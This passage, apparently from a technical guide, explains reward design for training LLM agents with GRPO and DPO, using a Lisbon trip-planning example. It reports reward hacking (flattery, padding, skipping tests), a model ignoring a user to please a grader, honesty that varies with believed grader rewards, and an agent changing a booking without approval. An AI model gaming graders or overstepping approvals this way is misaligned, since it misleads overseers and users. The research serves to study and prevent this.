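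The second method, iStar, trains its scorer on fresh attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first circulated it as OPRL, short for online process reward learning, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, describe the final version. Each round works like this:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a checker or judge scores each result.
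2. The scorer, a second language model $\pi_\phi$, gives every step a reward based on how likely it considers the action, compared with the agent that took it:

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

3. The scorer trains on pairs of good and bad attempts from the same batch, using the multi-turn DPO loss with the agent's latest snapshot, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference model.
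4. The step rewards become advantages by the usual formula, with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps in all eight attempts. The agent trains on the sum of the step advantage and the attempt's advantage.

Suppose the scorer assigns the bad Lisbon booking half the probability that the agent did, and an earlier check of the street's gradient twice the probability. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the rewards for these steps are −0.035 and +0.035. If the step rewards in the group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the step advantages are −1.73 and +1.73. Adding the failed attempt's advantage of −0.58 gives −2.31 for the booking and +1.16 for the gradient check. The agent therefore learns to repeat a good step from a failed attempt, which neither plain GRPO nor whole-trajectory DPO can do in a single update.

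The OPRL version includes a proof that the step rewards don't change which policy is best. Over an attempt, the step rewards add up to the attempt's hidden score plus a constant, so they affect only the timing of the credit. The proof assumes a perfectly trained scorer and Bradley–Terry preferences, and the final version omits it. In conversations, the scorer can also credit the agent's actions for results that were due to luck, for the same reason that multi-turn DPO can.

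Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. They combined it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO whose baseline for each attempt is the average score of the others. Success rates for 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
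| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

iStar's learned rewards made a real difference on VisualSokoban, while GiGPO's same-state comparisons did not. But iStar is sensitive to the weight given to step advantages. With equal weights, its success rate on WebShop was 89.1% in a single run, compared with 79.7% when step advantages had half the weight and 78.1% when they had double.

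On SOTOPIA's social conversations, no checker exists and exact states almost never repeat, so GiGPO doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues treated conversations with a goal score above 6 out of 10 as good and the rest as bad. GPT-4o graded the results:

| Method | Hard scenarios, talking to a copy | All scenarios, talking to a copy | Hard scenarios, talking to GPT-4o | All scenarios, talking to GPT-4o |
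|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen 7B | 6.97 | 8.31 | 6.42 | 7.84 |
| GRPO with iStar, Qwen 7B | 7.11 | 8.42 | 6.76 | 8.36 |
| GRPO, Llama 8B | 7.92 | 9.12 | 6.68 | 8.14 |
| GRPO with iStar, Llama 8B | 8.06 | 9.20 | 7.16 | 8.45 |

The paper describes the Llama model's gains on hard scenarios as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%. The gain is barely larger than the variation between runs when the model talks to a copy of itself, but clearer when it talks to GPT-4o. The Llama agent trained directly with online multi-turn DPO scored only 6.68 on hard scenarios when talking to a copy of itself, well below plain GRPO, so in this setting the DPO loss was more useful for scoring steps than for training the agent.

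iStar used the same number of attempts as its baselines, but it also had to store and train a second model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, lists the lack of an explicit reward model as iStar's main advantage, which is true only in the sense that the second model is a language model trained with DPO. Liu and colleagues report that iStar still came out ahead for the same number of GPU hours, because generating attempts takes most of the time and iStar's agents finished in fewer steps.

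iStar is practical for the Lisbon agent because nobody has to label individual steps; a judge of finished plans is enough to train the scorer. But the scorer learns the judge's preferences, so if the judge rates long, confident itineraries higher, the agent will earn step rewards for the searches and bookings that lead to them.

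## How can open-ended work be scored, and how do models exploit the score?

A score can differ from what the developer wants, as when a judge prefers long, confident itineraries. Reward hacking means raising such a score without improving the work. A developer can base the score on the final result, a written list of criteria, a model of human preferences or the agent's own internal states, and each has its own weaknesses. These weaknesses affect both GRPO and DPO, because the two often share a scorer. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a cycle in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores new responses, and the developer then trains on the results with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling.

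### Checking what the agent left behind

Some open-ended tasks leave records that a program can check. In an example from Microsoft, an agent told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. A judge reading only the reply might have scored the task as a success.

Microsoft built ThinkingBox to catch such failures. It runs an agent in an isolated environment with tools and a database, has a simulated user answer the agent's questions, and then inspects the records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes 507 test tasks from retail, hospitality, car insurance, and internal IT and personnel support. Each task's checks accept any valid route to the right final state and reject wrong, missing or extra changes. A clean ending was poor evidence of success, because many failed attempts also ended cleanly after making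 valid changes to the database.

The checks can also serve as rewards. Kundu and Milletari report in *ThinkingBox* (2026) that Microsoft used them to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, for 50 steps. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, identifies the algorithm as GRPO and gives the results of 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
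|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

In one task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking unchanged every time, and in 19 attempts all the records matched what the check expected.

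As in the earlier experiments on exploration, GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. The number of tasks it could solve at all fell by seven, which may be chance. Reliability is hard to judge from an average pass rate. The trained model passed slightly more attempts than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which passed 58.31%, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on 231 tasks, more than twice as many as the trained model did.

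Microsoft trained on 187 tasks that the untrained model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. It's less clear how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's blog post called the test out of distribution, while the code repository described the test tasks as unseen tasks from the same workflow domains and said it was not claiming they were out of distribution.

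Microsoft notes that for a final-state check to be reliable, the developer has to control the starting state and every way it can change. A live booking site meets neither condition, since other customers take rooms while the agent works. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes two more precautions that ThinkingBox takes. It hides how the grading works from the model, which makes it harder for the model to aim at the check instead of the task. It also doesn't count infrastructure failures as failed attempts, because otherwise GRPO would penalise whatever the agent was doing when a server crashed.

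A wrong method can also produce the right final result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The usual reward checks whether a query returns the expected rows, but queries with different meanings can return the same rows. If a user asks for hotels under €100 and the model searches for hotels at €100 or less, the results match unless some hotel costs exactly €100. The reward also doesn't check whether the model used the background knowledge supplied with the question. Zhu and colleagues reshaped the reward and had experts verify the training data. Their model passed human-level accuracy, which is about 93% on the standard benchmark.

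Checking the Lisbon agent's bookings can't show whether the days are pleasant, because a database doesn't record pleasantness. Some ThinkingBox tasks also check the agent's reply for required properties, but this helps only with properties someone thought to specify.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge applies one at a time or all together. It replaces the vague question of how good a plan is with narrower ones that are easier to answer consistently. The simplest way to turn the answers into a reward is a weighted sum:

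$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ applies to the plan and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a developer writes the following rubric for the Lisbon request:

| Criterion | Points | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs less than €900 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Avoids steep climbs | 10 | yes | no |
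| Leaves time to rest every afternoon | 5 | no | yes |
| Suggests places to eat near the route | 3 | yes | yes |
| Invents an opening time | −8 | yes | no |
| Score | | 15/28 = 0.54 | 18/28 = 0.64 |

Plan B gets the higher score even though it sends the grandmother up a staircase. In a weighted sum, enough minor strengths can make up for a fault that ruins the trip. The developer could give the criterion on climbs more weight, or make it a gate, so that any plan with a steep climb scores 0. A gate suits hard requirements, and where possible a program, rather than the judge, should check it. But if the agent rarely passes the gate, most groups will contain only zeros, and the agent will learn nothing from them about the rest of the rubric.

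*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, scored with more than 48,000 distinct criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model applies the criteria, and OpenAI found that its verdicts agreed with physicians' verdicts on the same responses about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This test did not check the rubric itself, which could omit something important even if the model applies every criterion correctly.

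Few developers can afford to hire hundreds of physicians to write rubrics, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write one for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. One version of the reward added up fixed weights for essential, important and optional criteria. In another, a judge model saw the whole rubric and gave a single overall score, which worked at least as well. The best version raised HealthBench scores by up to about 30%, in relative terms, over a judge that gave an overall grade without a rubric. Rubrics also helped small judge models more than large ones. But rubrics that the model wrote without a reference answer were less useful, and open-ended tasks such as planning a three-day trip to Lisbon have no reference answer.

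Rubrics can also produce the preference pairs that DPO trains on. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a checklist from each user's instruction, scored several responses against it, and used the scores to choose a preferred and a rejected response. This was the only method they compared that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five of their benchmarks.

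Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) extends this task-by-task approach to long professional work, using reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks such as writing diligence memos and litigation chronologies. The company argues that a defensible reward for such work has to fit the particular task. Training raised the base model's average score across six benchmarks by 4.1 points and reduced the number of tokens it wrote by 6.5%. Because this compares the model only with itself before training, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rewards and how much from practice on relevant tasks.

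Models exploit rubrics too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of rubrics, and it learned to open by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer. They added a rubric that penalised both habits. This kind of fix works only for exploits that developers have already noticed.

Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria can also leave GRPO with no update, because as the agent improves, all eight Lisbon plans may meet the same criteria and get the same score. Asking the judge for a finer grade breaks the ties but may only add noise, since its scores for similar plans can differ by no more than its random error, a state called discriminative collapse.

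### Modelling what people prefer

Instead of writing criteria, a developer can collect comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. The model reads a request and a response and outputs one number. It is usually trained with DPO's loss, except that the difference between the two responses' scores replaces the margin $m$. The trained model can score as many new plans as GRPO needs, and it can learn preferences that nobody has managed to put into a rubric.

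When scores are learned from comparisons, only the differences between them are meaningful, so a rule such as "discard every plan that scores below 0" wouldn't work.

The main weakness of a learned reward model is that its scores are reliable only on text like its training data, and training moves the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates. The KL penalty is meant to limit this. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because, as quoted in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" when reinforcement learning runs at large scale. DeepSeek could score mathematics and code with fixed rules instead. Such rules are mostly unavailable for travel plans, so a developer may have to accept a learned reward model and correct for its biases, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with length.

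Christiano and colleagues' original remedy was to keep collecting human comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. This still works in principle, because new comparisons correct the reward model where the agent is exploiting it. But as with online DPO, people can't judge long attempts fast enough.

### Reading the agent's internal states

A language model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answers are right. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read that information. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the probe's inputs. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tried to use such probes to reward every step of an agent's work.

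The usual kind of probe reads the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. Kim and colleagues tested these probes on cases in which an agent had already made a mistake and its next step either continued the error smoothly or corrected it. The probes did no better than chance and tended to rank the continued error above the correction. They seem to measure whether a step is consistent with the earlier ones. If the Lisbon agent has wrongly assumed that its hotel is on a flat street, a step that plans a walk from the front door is more consistent with the earlier steps than one that questions the assumption. With such a probe as the reward, training would discourage the agent from correcting its own mistakes.

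Probes that read attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text, did well above chance on these cases but worse than hidden-state probes when the history was clean. PAIR combines the two in stages:

$$s_{\text{bc}} = \sigma(w_1\cdot h + b_1), \qquad s_{\text{final}} = \sigma(w_2\cdot[a;\,s_{\text{bc}}] + b_2)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is a list of attention statistics, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues train the first probe on clean histories and freeze it. The second learns from both clean and faulty histories when to rely on the first and when to correct it. It needs labelled steps once, before the agent's training starts. When they left one of four error types out of its training data, it ranked steps of that type only slightly worse.

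They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of tool-using tasks. Average success rates over three runs, in percent, were:

| Source of the reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Hidden-state probe (last token) | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Attention probe (all layers) | 22.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR's score used directly | 23.0 | 41.5 |
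| PAIR's score against the running average | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The last two rows differ because PAIR gave similar scores to attempts at the same task, and the variation within a group, which GRPO needs, shrank quickly during training. Kim and colleagues therefore rewarded each step for how its score compared with the attempt's average up to then, instead of for its score alone. This change took PAIR from slightly worse than the judge to about three points better on ToolBench and one point better on GTA, where results varied by about four points between runs. The judge's scores apparently didn't get the same treatment, so the comparison favours PAIR a little. PAIR's computational advantage is much clearer, since the judge needs a separate model call for every step.

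PAIR's reward can also saturate if training moves too fast. With larger learning rates, nearly every step the agent took scored close to the maximum within 100 training steps. An agent's success rate can't improve that quickly, so the score has probably stopped tracking success. This is likely because PAIR's probes read the internal states of the same model that GRPO is training. The probes are frozen, but training can change those states in ways that raise the reward without improving the agent's actions. An outside judge stays the same while the agent changes, but flattery and padding, which a probe never reads directly, can influence its scores.

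### Why more training can make the work worse

Quality falls when the agent can control something that the judge overvalues. Random errors in the judge's scores, unrelated to anything the agent can control, would average out over many attempts and only slow training.

Suppose the true quality of a Lisbon plan depends on its length $\ell$, in thousands of words, as $4\ell - \ell^2$. Extra detail helps up to 2,000 words and then gets in the way. The judge sees the true quality but adds $2\ell$, because it likes length. As training makes the plans longer, both numbers change:

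| Length in words | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 9 | 3 |

Up to 2,000 words, the judge's score and the quality for the user rise together. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while quality falls back to where it started, so a developer who watches only the score won't see the decline.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since nobody can ask people about millions of responses, they let one large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. The true score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

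$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta'\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model. This peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta'$ is 0.4, for instance, the best policy has a KL divergence of about 20, and at about 148 the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models allowed the true score to climb higher before it fell. The experiment can't reveal flaws that the large and small models share, so the real decline could start earlier.

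The process by which a bad habit spreads is the same as the one for a good habit. If an update multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by a factor $w(y)$ whose average is 1, the average level of any trait $z$ changes by

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y)\,z(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\,z(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread by natural selection. Suppose half of the agent's plans flatter the user, with an average advantage of +0.3, against −0.3 for the others. If each update multiplies a plan's probability by $1 + 0.1A$, where $A$ is the plan's advantage, one update raises the share of flattering plans from 50% to 51.5%. Flattery would spread just as fast if it didn't cause the higher scores and the plans that contained it merely happened to be better in some other way.

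*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with GRPO on a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. When none of the available responses had the trait, it could neither rise nor fall. So an agent picks up an exploit only after at least one of its attempts contains it, and methods for finding rare good behaviour will find rare exploits too.

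Small projects run into the same problem. Alshehri (2026), in *Teaching an LLM to Explore*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to search through documents, with extra rewards for intermediate steps that looked useful. The agent exploited a shortcut these rewards created. At one stage, half of its outputs described an action instead of answering the question. Of three training runs, the one with the lowest reward produced the best model. Three runs with different rewards can't establish a general rule, but they illustrate why a developer can't compare agents by the rewards they earned in training.

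The most direct defence is to measure quality with something other than the training score. A second judge with different biases, a few expert reviews or a final-state check can show when quality peaks, so the developer can stop training there. Another defence is to treat the reward as uncertain. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single reward with a range of possible reward functions and trains on sets of responses. Suppose the developer can't tell whether the Lisbon family would prefer museums or food. Two museum plans satisfy them half the time, but a set with one museum plan and one food plan always includes one they like. This discourages the agent from settling on the style that a single judge prefers, although it helps less if the user wants only one plan.

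### DPO's pairs carry the judge's tastes

DPO learns an implicit reward from preference pairs, and anything that predicts which attempt won becomes part of that reward. This happens even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and offline DPO doesn't use a judge to score the agent's new attempts.

Suppose Lisbon plans are either long or short and the judge picks the long one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the long plan's reward is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. DPO's exact solution multiplies the odds of a long plan by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the reference model writes long and short plans equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model writes a long one 99.98% of the time, even though the judge preferred it only 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to the same pairs, with the same $\beta$, would give the same result.

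Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested for this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with different values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. As the models moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found. With a small $\beta$, quality often began to fall before the model finished one pass through the data. DPO therefore needs early stopping and an outside measure of quality as much as GRPO does. The loss on the training pairs can't replace that measure, because it usually keeps improving after quality starts to fall.

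An agent trained with GRPO or online DPO can discover an exploit that no stored attempt contains, and the judge will then reward it whenever it appears. With offline DPO, the developer can search the dataset for obvious biases before training, for instance by checking how often the longer attempt won, but no judge scores any new kind of output the agent starts to produce.

Tripathi and colleagues found a judge's pairwise verdicts much easier to flip than its scores, so asking it to compare attempts isn't necessarily safer than asking it to score them.

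### When a model learns what the grader wants

A model can hack a reward without having any beliefs about the grader. For example, it might add a line that skips difficult tests simply because doing so has earned reward before. More generally, a model might form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is harder to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

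Some models reason openly about graders. In one evaluation, a user asked a late training checkpoint of a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data seemed to show that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4. But a model can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, so Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to measure how these beliefs affect behaviour.

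They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain feature of code, such as a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list in Python), while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers an ordinary loop. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the feature $f$:

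$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. If the model followed the other authority instead, the gap would be negative. The comparison needs a second authority because the effect of a single belief would be ambiguous. A model given only the claim that graders like list comprehensions might use them more often because it infers that users like them too, or just because the claim mentioned them.

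They applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation, the gap stayed small. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

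The effect went beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like that might pass an honesty test because it assumes the test rewards honesty.

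Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack its rewards, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which fit Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the habit less deeply. The researchers also trained three models to please one authority each, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right authority every time. These results are fairly good evidence that the gap measures something real, but the evidence that it grows during ordinary training comes from a single run.

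### Many environments and one common strategy

Developers often train agents in many environments so that they cope with unfamiliar tasks, but this variety may also favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers confirmed the framework in several reinforcement-learning setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

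A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own narrow trick that starts with a weight of 1%, while reward-seeking works in every environment but starts at one in a million. Suppose also that a strategy's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, if the whole training budget rewards it. With a single environment, both grow equally, and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. With the same budget spread over 20 environments, each trick is rewarded in only a twentieth of the training and grows by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, to 1.6%. Reward-seeking is rewarded throughout and grows by the full $e^{10}$, to 2.2%.

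*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start, and the variety needed plotted against that starting probability is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. This is still a hypothesis about real models. The o3 results fit it but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments.

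The same argument applies to good strategies, such as reading the request carefully and checking what a tool returned. These also work in nearly every environment, and a model probably starts out using them far more often than it reasons about graders. Varied training favors reward-seeking over these strategies only where graders reward something other than good work, so adding environments with flawed graders could do more harm than adding none. A developer who trains the Lisbon agent on twenty other kinds of task should look for exploits in each grader separately, because the agent can carry a habit from one task to the rest.

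There's some evidence that training can also spread better traits. OpenAI added a small amount of data to a realistic reinforcement-learning run to reward beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, even when the added data came from only one domain. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest some caution, because a model that has learned to recognise what graders reward would also do well on such evaluations. It would be useful to measure the grader gap of OpenAI's model too.

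No published study appears to have compared reward-seeking after GRPO with reward-seeking after DPO. Offline DPO may teach reward-seeking even though the model never tries out behaviour to see what scores well, because pairs chosen by one judge across many tasks train the model towards whatever that judge prefers. Højmark and colleagues made a model favour its grader by fine-tuning it on examples alone. Online DPO, in which a judge labels the model's own attempts, is similar enough to GRPO that a large difference would be surprising. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to settle the question by training two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same judge, one with GRPO and one with DPO, and comparing their grader gaps.

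## What happens when GRPO is given rankings instead of scores?

A judge's scores may be too coarse or noisy to separate similar plans, even when the agent isn't exploiting the judge. Several methods therefore have the judge compare attempts with one another, then convert the resulting ranking into rewards for GRPO.

### Noise at full strength

Suppose a judge scores four Lisbon plans 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so GRPO gives the plans advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. Scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If the judge read the plans again and swapped the 0.84 and the 0.86, the update would reverse.

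This is discriminative collapse, which Zhang and colleagues measured in *ArenaRL* by having a judge score the same attempts repeatedly. Scores varied about as much between attempts as they did when the judge rescored a single attempt. Because the variation between attempts includes that noise, little of it could reflect real differences. They expect the problem to grow during training, as the agent's attempts become better and more alike. *RRC* (2026) describes a related fault in a judge trained to predict preferences, whose probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and so did little to separate responses of similar quality.

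GRPO still amplifies small differences between plans when it is given rankings instead of scores. Four ranked plans get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether they are very different or practically identical. Ranking therefore helps only if the judge orders plans more reliably when it sees them side by side than when it scores them separately.

### A knockout tournament

Alibaba's ArenaRL ranks eight Lisbon plans like this:

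1. The agent writes one plan greedily, always choosing its most probable next token, and seven more by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the greedy plan. It reads the reasoning, tool calls and final answer of both attempts, applies a rubric and scores each one. It then repeats the comparison in the opposite order, and ArenaRL adds up the scores to offset any preference for whichever plan comes first.
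3. These scores determine the seeds, from 1 to 8. The greedy plan uses its average over the seven comparisons.
4. Seed 1 plays seed 8, seed 2 plays seed 7, and so on. Losers drop out until one plan is left, which takes seven more comparisons.
5. Plans that survive longer rank higher. Among plans that lost in the same round, those with higher total scores from their comparisons rank higher.

If the winner has rank 0 and the last of $N$ attempts has rank $N-1$, the reward is

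$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

For eight plans, GRPO's usual formula turns these rewards into advantages of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

Seeding matters because a knockout tournament can eliminate a good plan too early. With a random draw of eight plans and a perfect judge, there is a 43% chance that the two best plans meet before the final. If they meet in the first round, the second-best plan can finish no higher than fifth, so its advantage is at most −0.22 instead of the +1.09 it would get for finishing second.

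The whole procedure takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five kinds of tournament, using groups of eight, and measured how often its travel plans beat a fixed set of reference plans:

| Tournament | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against the greedy one | 7 | 27.8% |
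| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The test had 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly three points. That is too large to rank the methods exactly from the table, but all five tournaments clearly helped, and the seeded knockout did about as well as comparing every pair.

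In the main experiments, the model first imitated demonstrations and then trained with ArenaRL or with ordinary judge scores. Open-Travel is the travel benchmark, and Open-DeepResearch asks for research reports based on web searches. ArenaRL used groups of 16 for travel and eight for research:

| Method | Open-Travel wins | Open-DeepResearch wins | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
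| GRPO with judge scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| GSPO with judge scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

Larger groups raised ArenaRL's win rate on Open-Travel, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16.

### One opponent or all of them

Two earlier methods also used comparisons with GRPO, but without a tournament. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. It picks one attempt from each group at random as a reference. Attempts that beat the reference get an advantage of +1, and all the others get −1. If the reference is the third-best of eight plans, the best two both get +1, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better. The method also discards groups in which the reference wins or loses nearly every comparison, since that reference was probably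 unusually good or bad.

GRPO with the pairwise judge produced better writing than GRPO with a conventional reward model, scoring 3.84 against 2.83 on an in-house test. The model trained on conventional scores wrote answers about 45% longer, with seven times as much text explaining why they were good. Yet the pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model at picking the better of two texts, with 57.5% against 64.7% on one test set and 54.8% against 62.8% on another. It probably led to better writing because it was harder to exploit.

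Human evaluators provided weaker support. They compared two versions of another model that had already been trained on examples, and rated them equal in 120 cases. They preferred the version trained on comparisons in 28 cases and the version trained on scores in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator by comparing every pair of images in a group and using each image's share of wins as its reward. When they scored each image separately instead, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the reward model. On a benchmark that checks whether images match their descriptions, the generator scored 61.3% before training, 63.6% after training on the best of the separate scores and 69.5% after training on comparisons. But the comparisons came from a different reward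 model, so ranking may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that win shares help partly because they spread out more than scores. A wider spread can't explain the benefit by itself, since GRPO divides rewards by their spread. Their other argument, that the order of two images is more reliable than a small difference in score, is more convincing. But a judge that slightly prefers dark images may still choose the darker one whenever two images are otherwise equal.

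### How much of the gain comes from ranking?

ArenaRL and its GRPO baseline differed in more than the form of the feedback. ArenaRL's judge saw the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge for the GRPO and GSPO baselines saw only the answer. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, reports results for the same model trained on Open-Travel with judges that compared only final answers. The model won 25.8% of its comparisons when trained with Writing-Zero's method and 32.2% with Pref-GRPO's, versus 16.4% when trained with GRPO on scores. Comparing answers alone, with Pref-GRPO's method, therefore achieved about 16 of the 25 points that ArenaRL gained over GRPO. The rest may come from judging the process, although the methods differ in other ways too.

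The research results need a different correction because their win rates count only valid answers. GRPO's 25.2% comes from just 17 reports. If missing answers counted as losses, the win rates would be about 64% for ArenaRL, 4% for GRPO and 5% for imitation alone. This widens ArenaRL's lead, but discriminative collapse can't easily explain it, because even a coarse judge can tell a finished report from a missing one. Something else in the baselines' setup probably contributed.

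Evaluation also resembled ArenaRL's training. Two models compared each new attempt with a reference attempt, and one of them, Qwen3-Max, had been ArenaRL's training judge. An agent that had learned to produce attempts Qwen3-Max rates highly would have an advantage. The reported figures average the two judges' results, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

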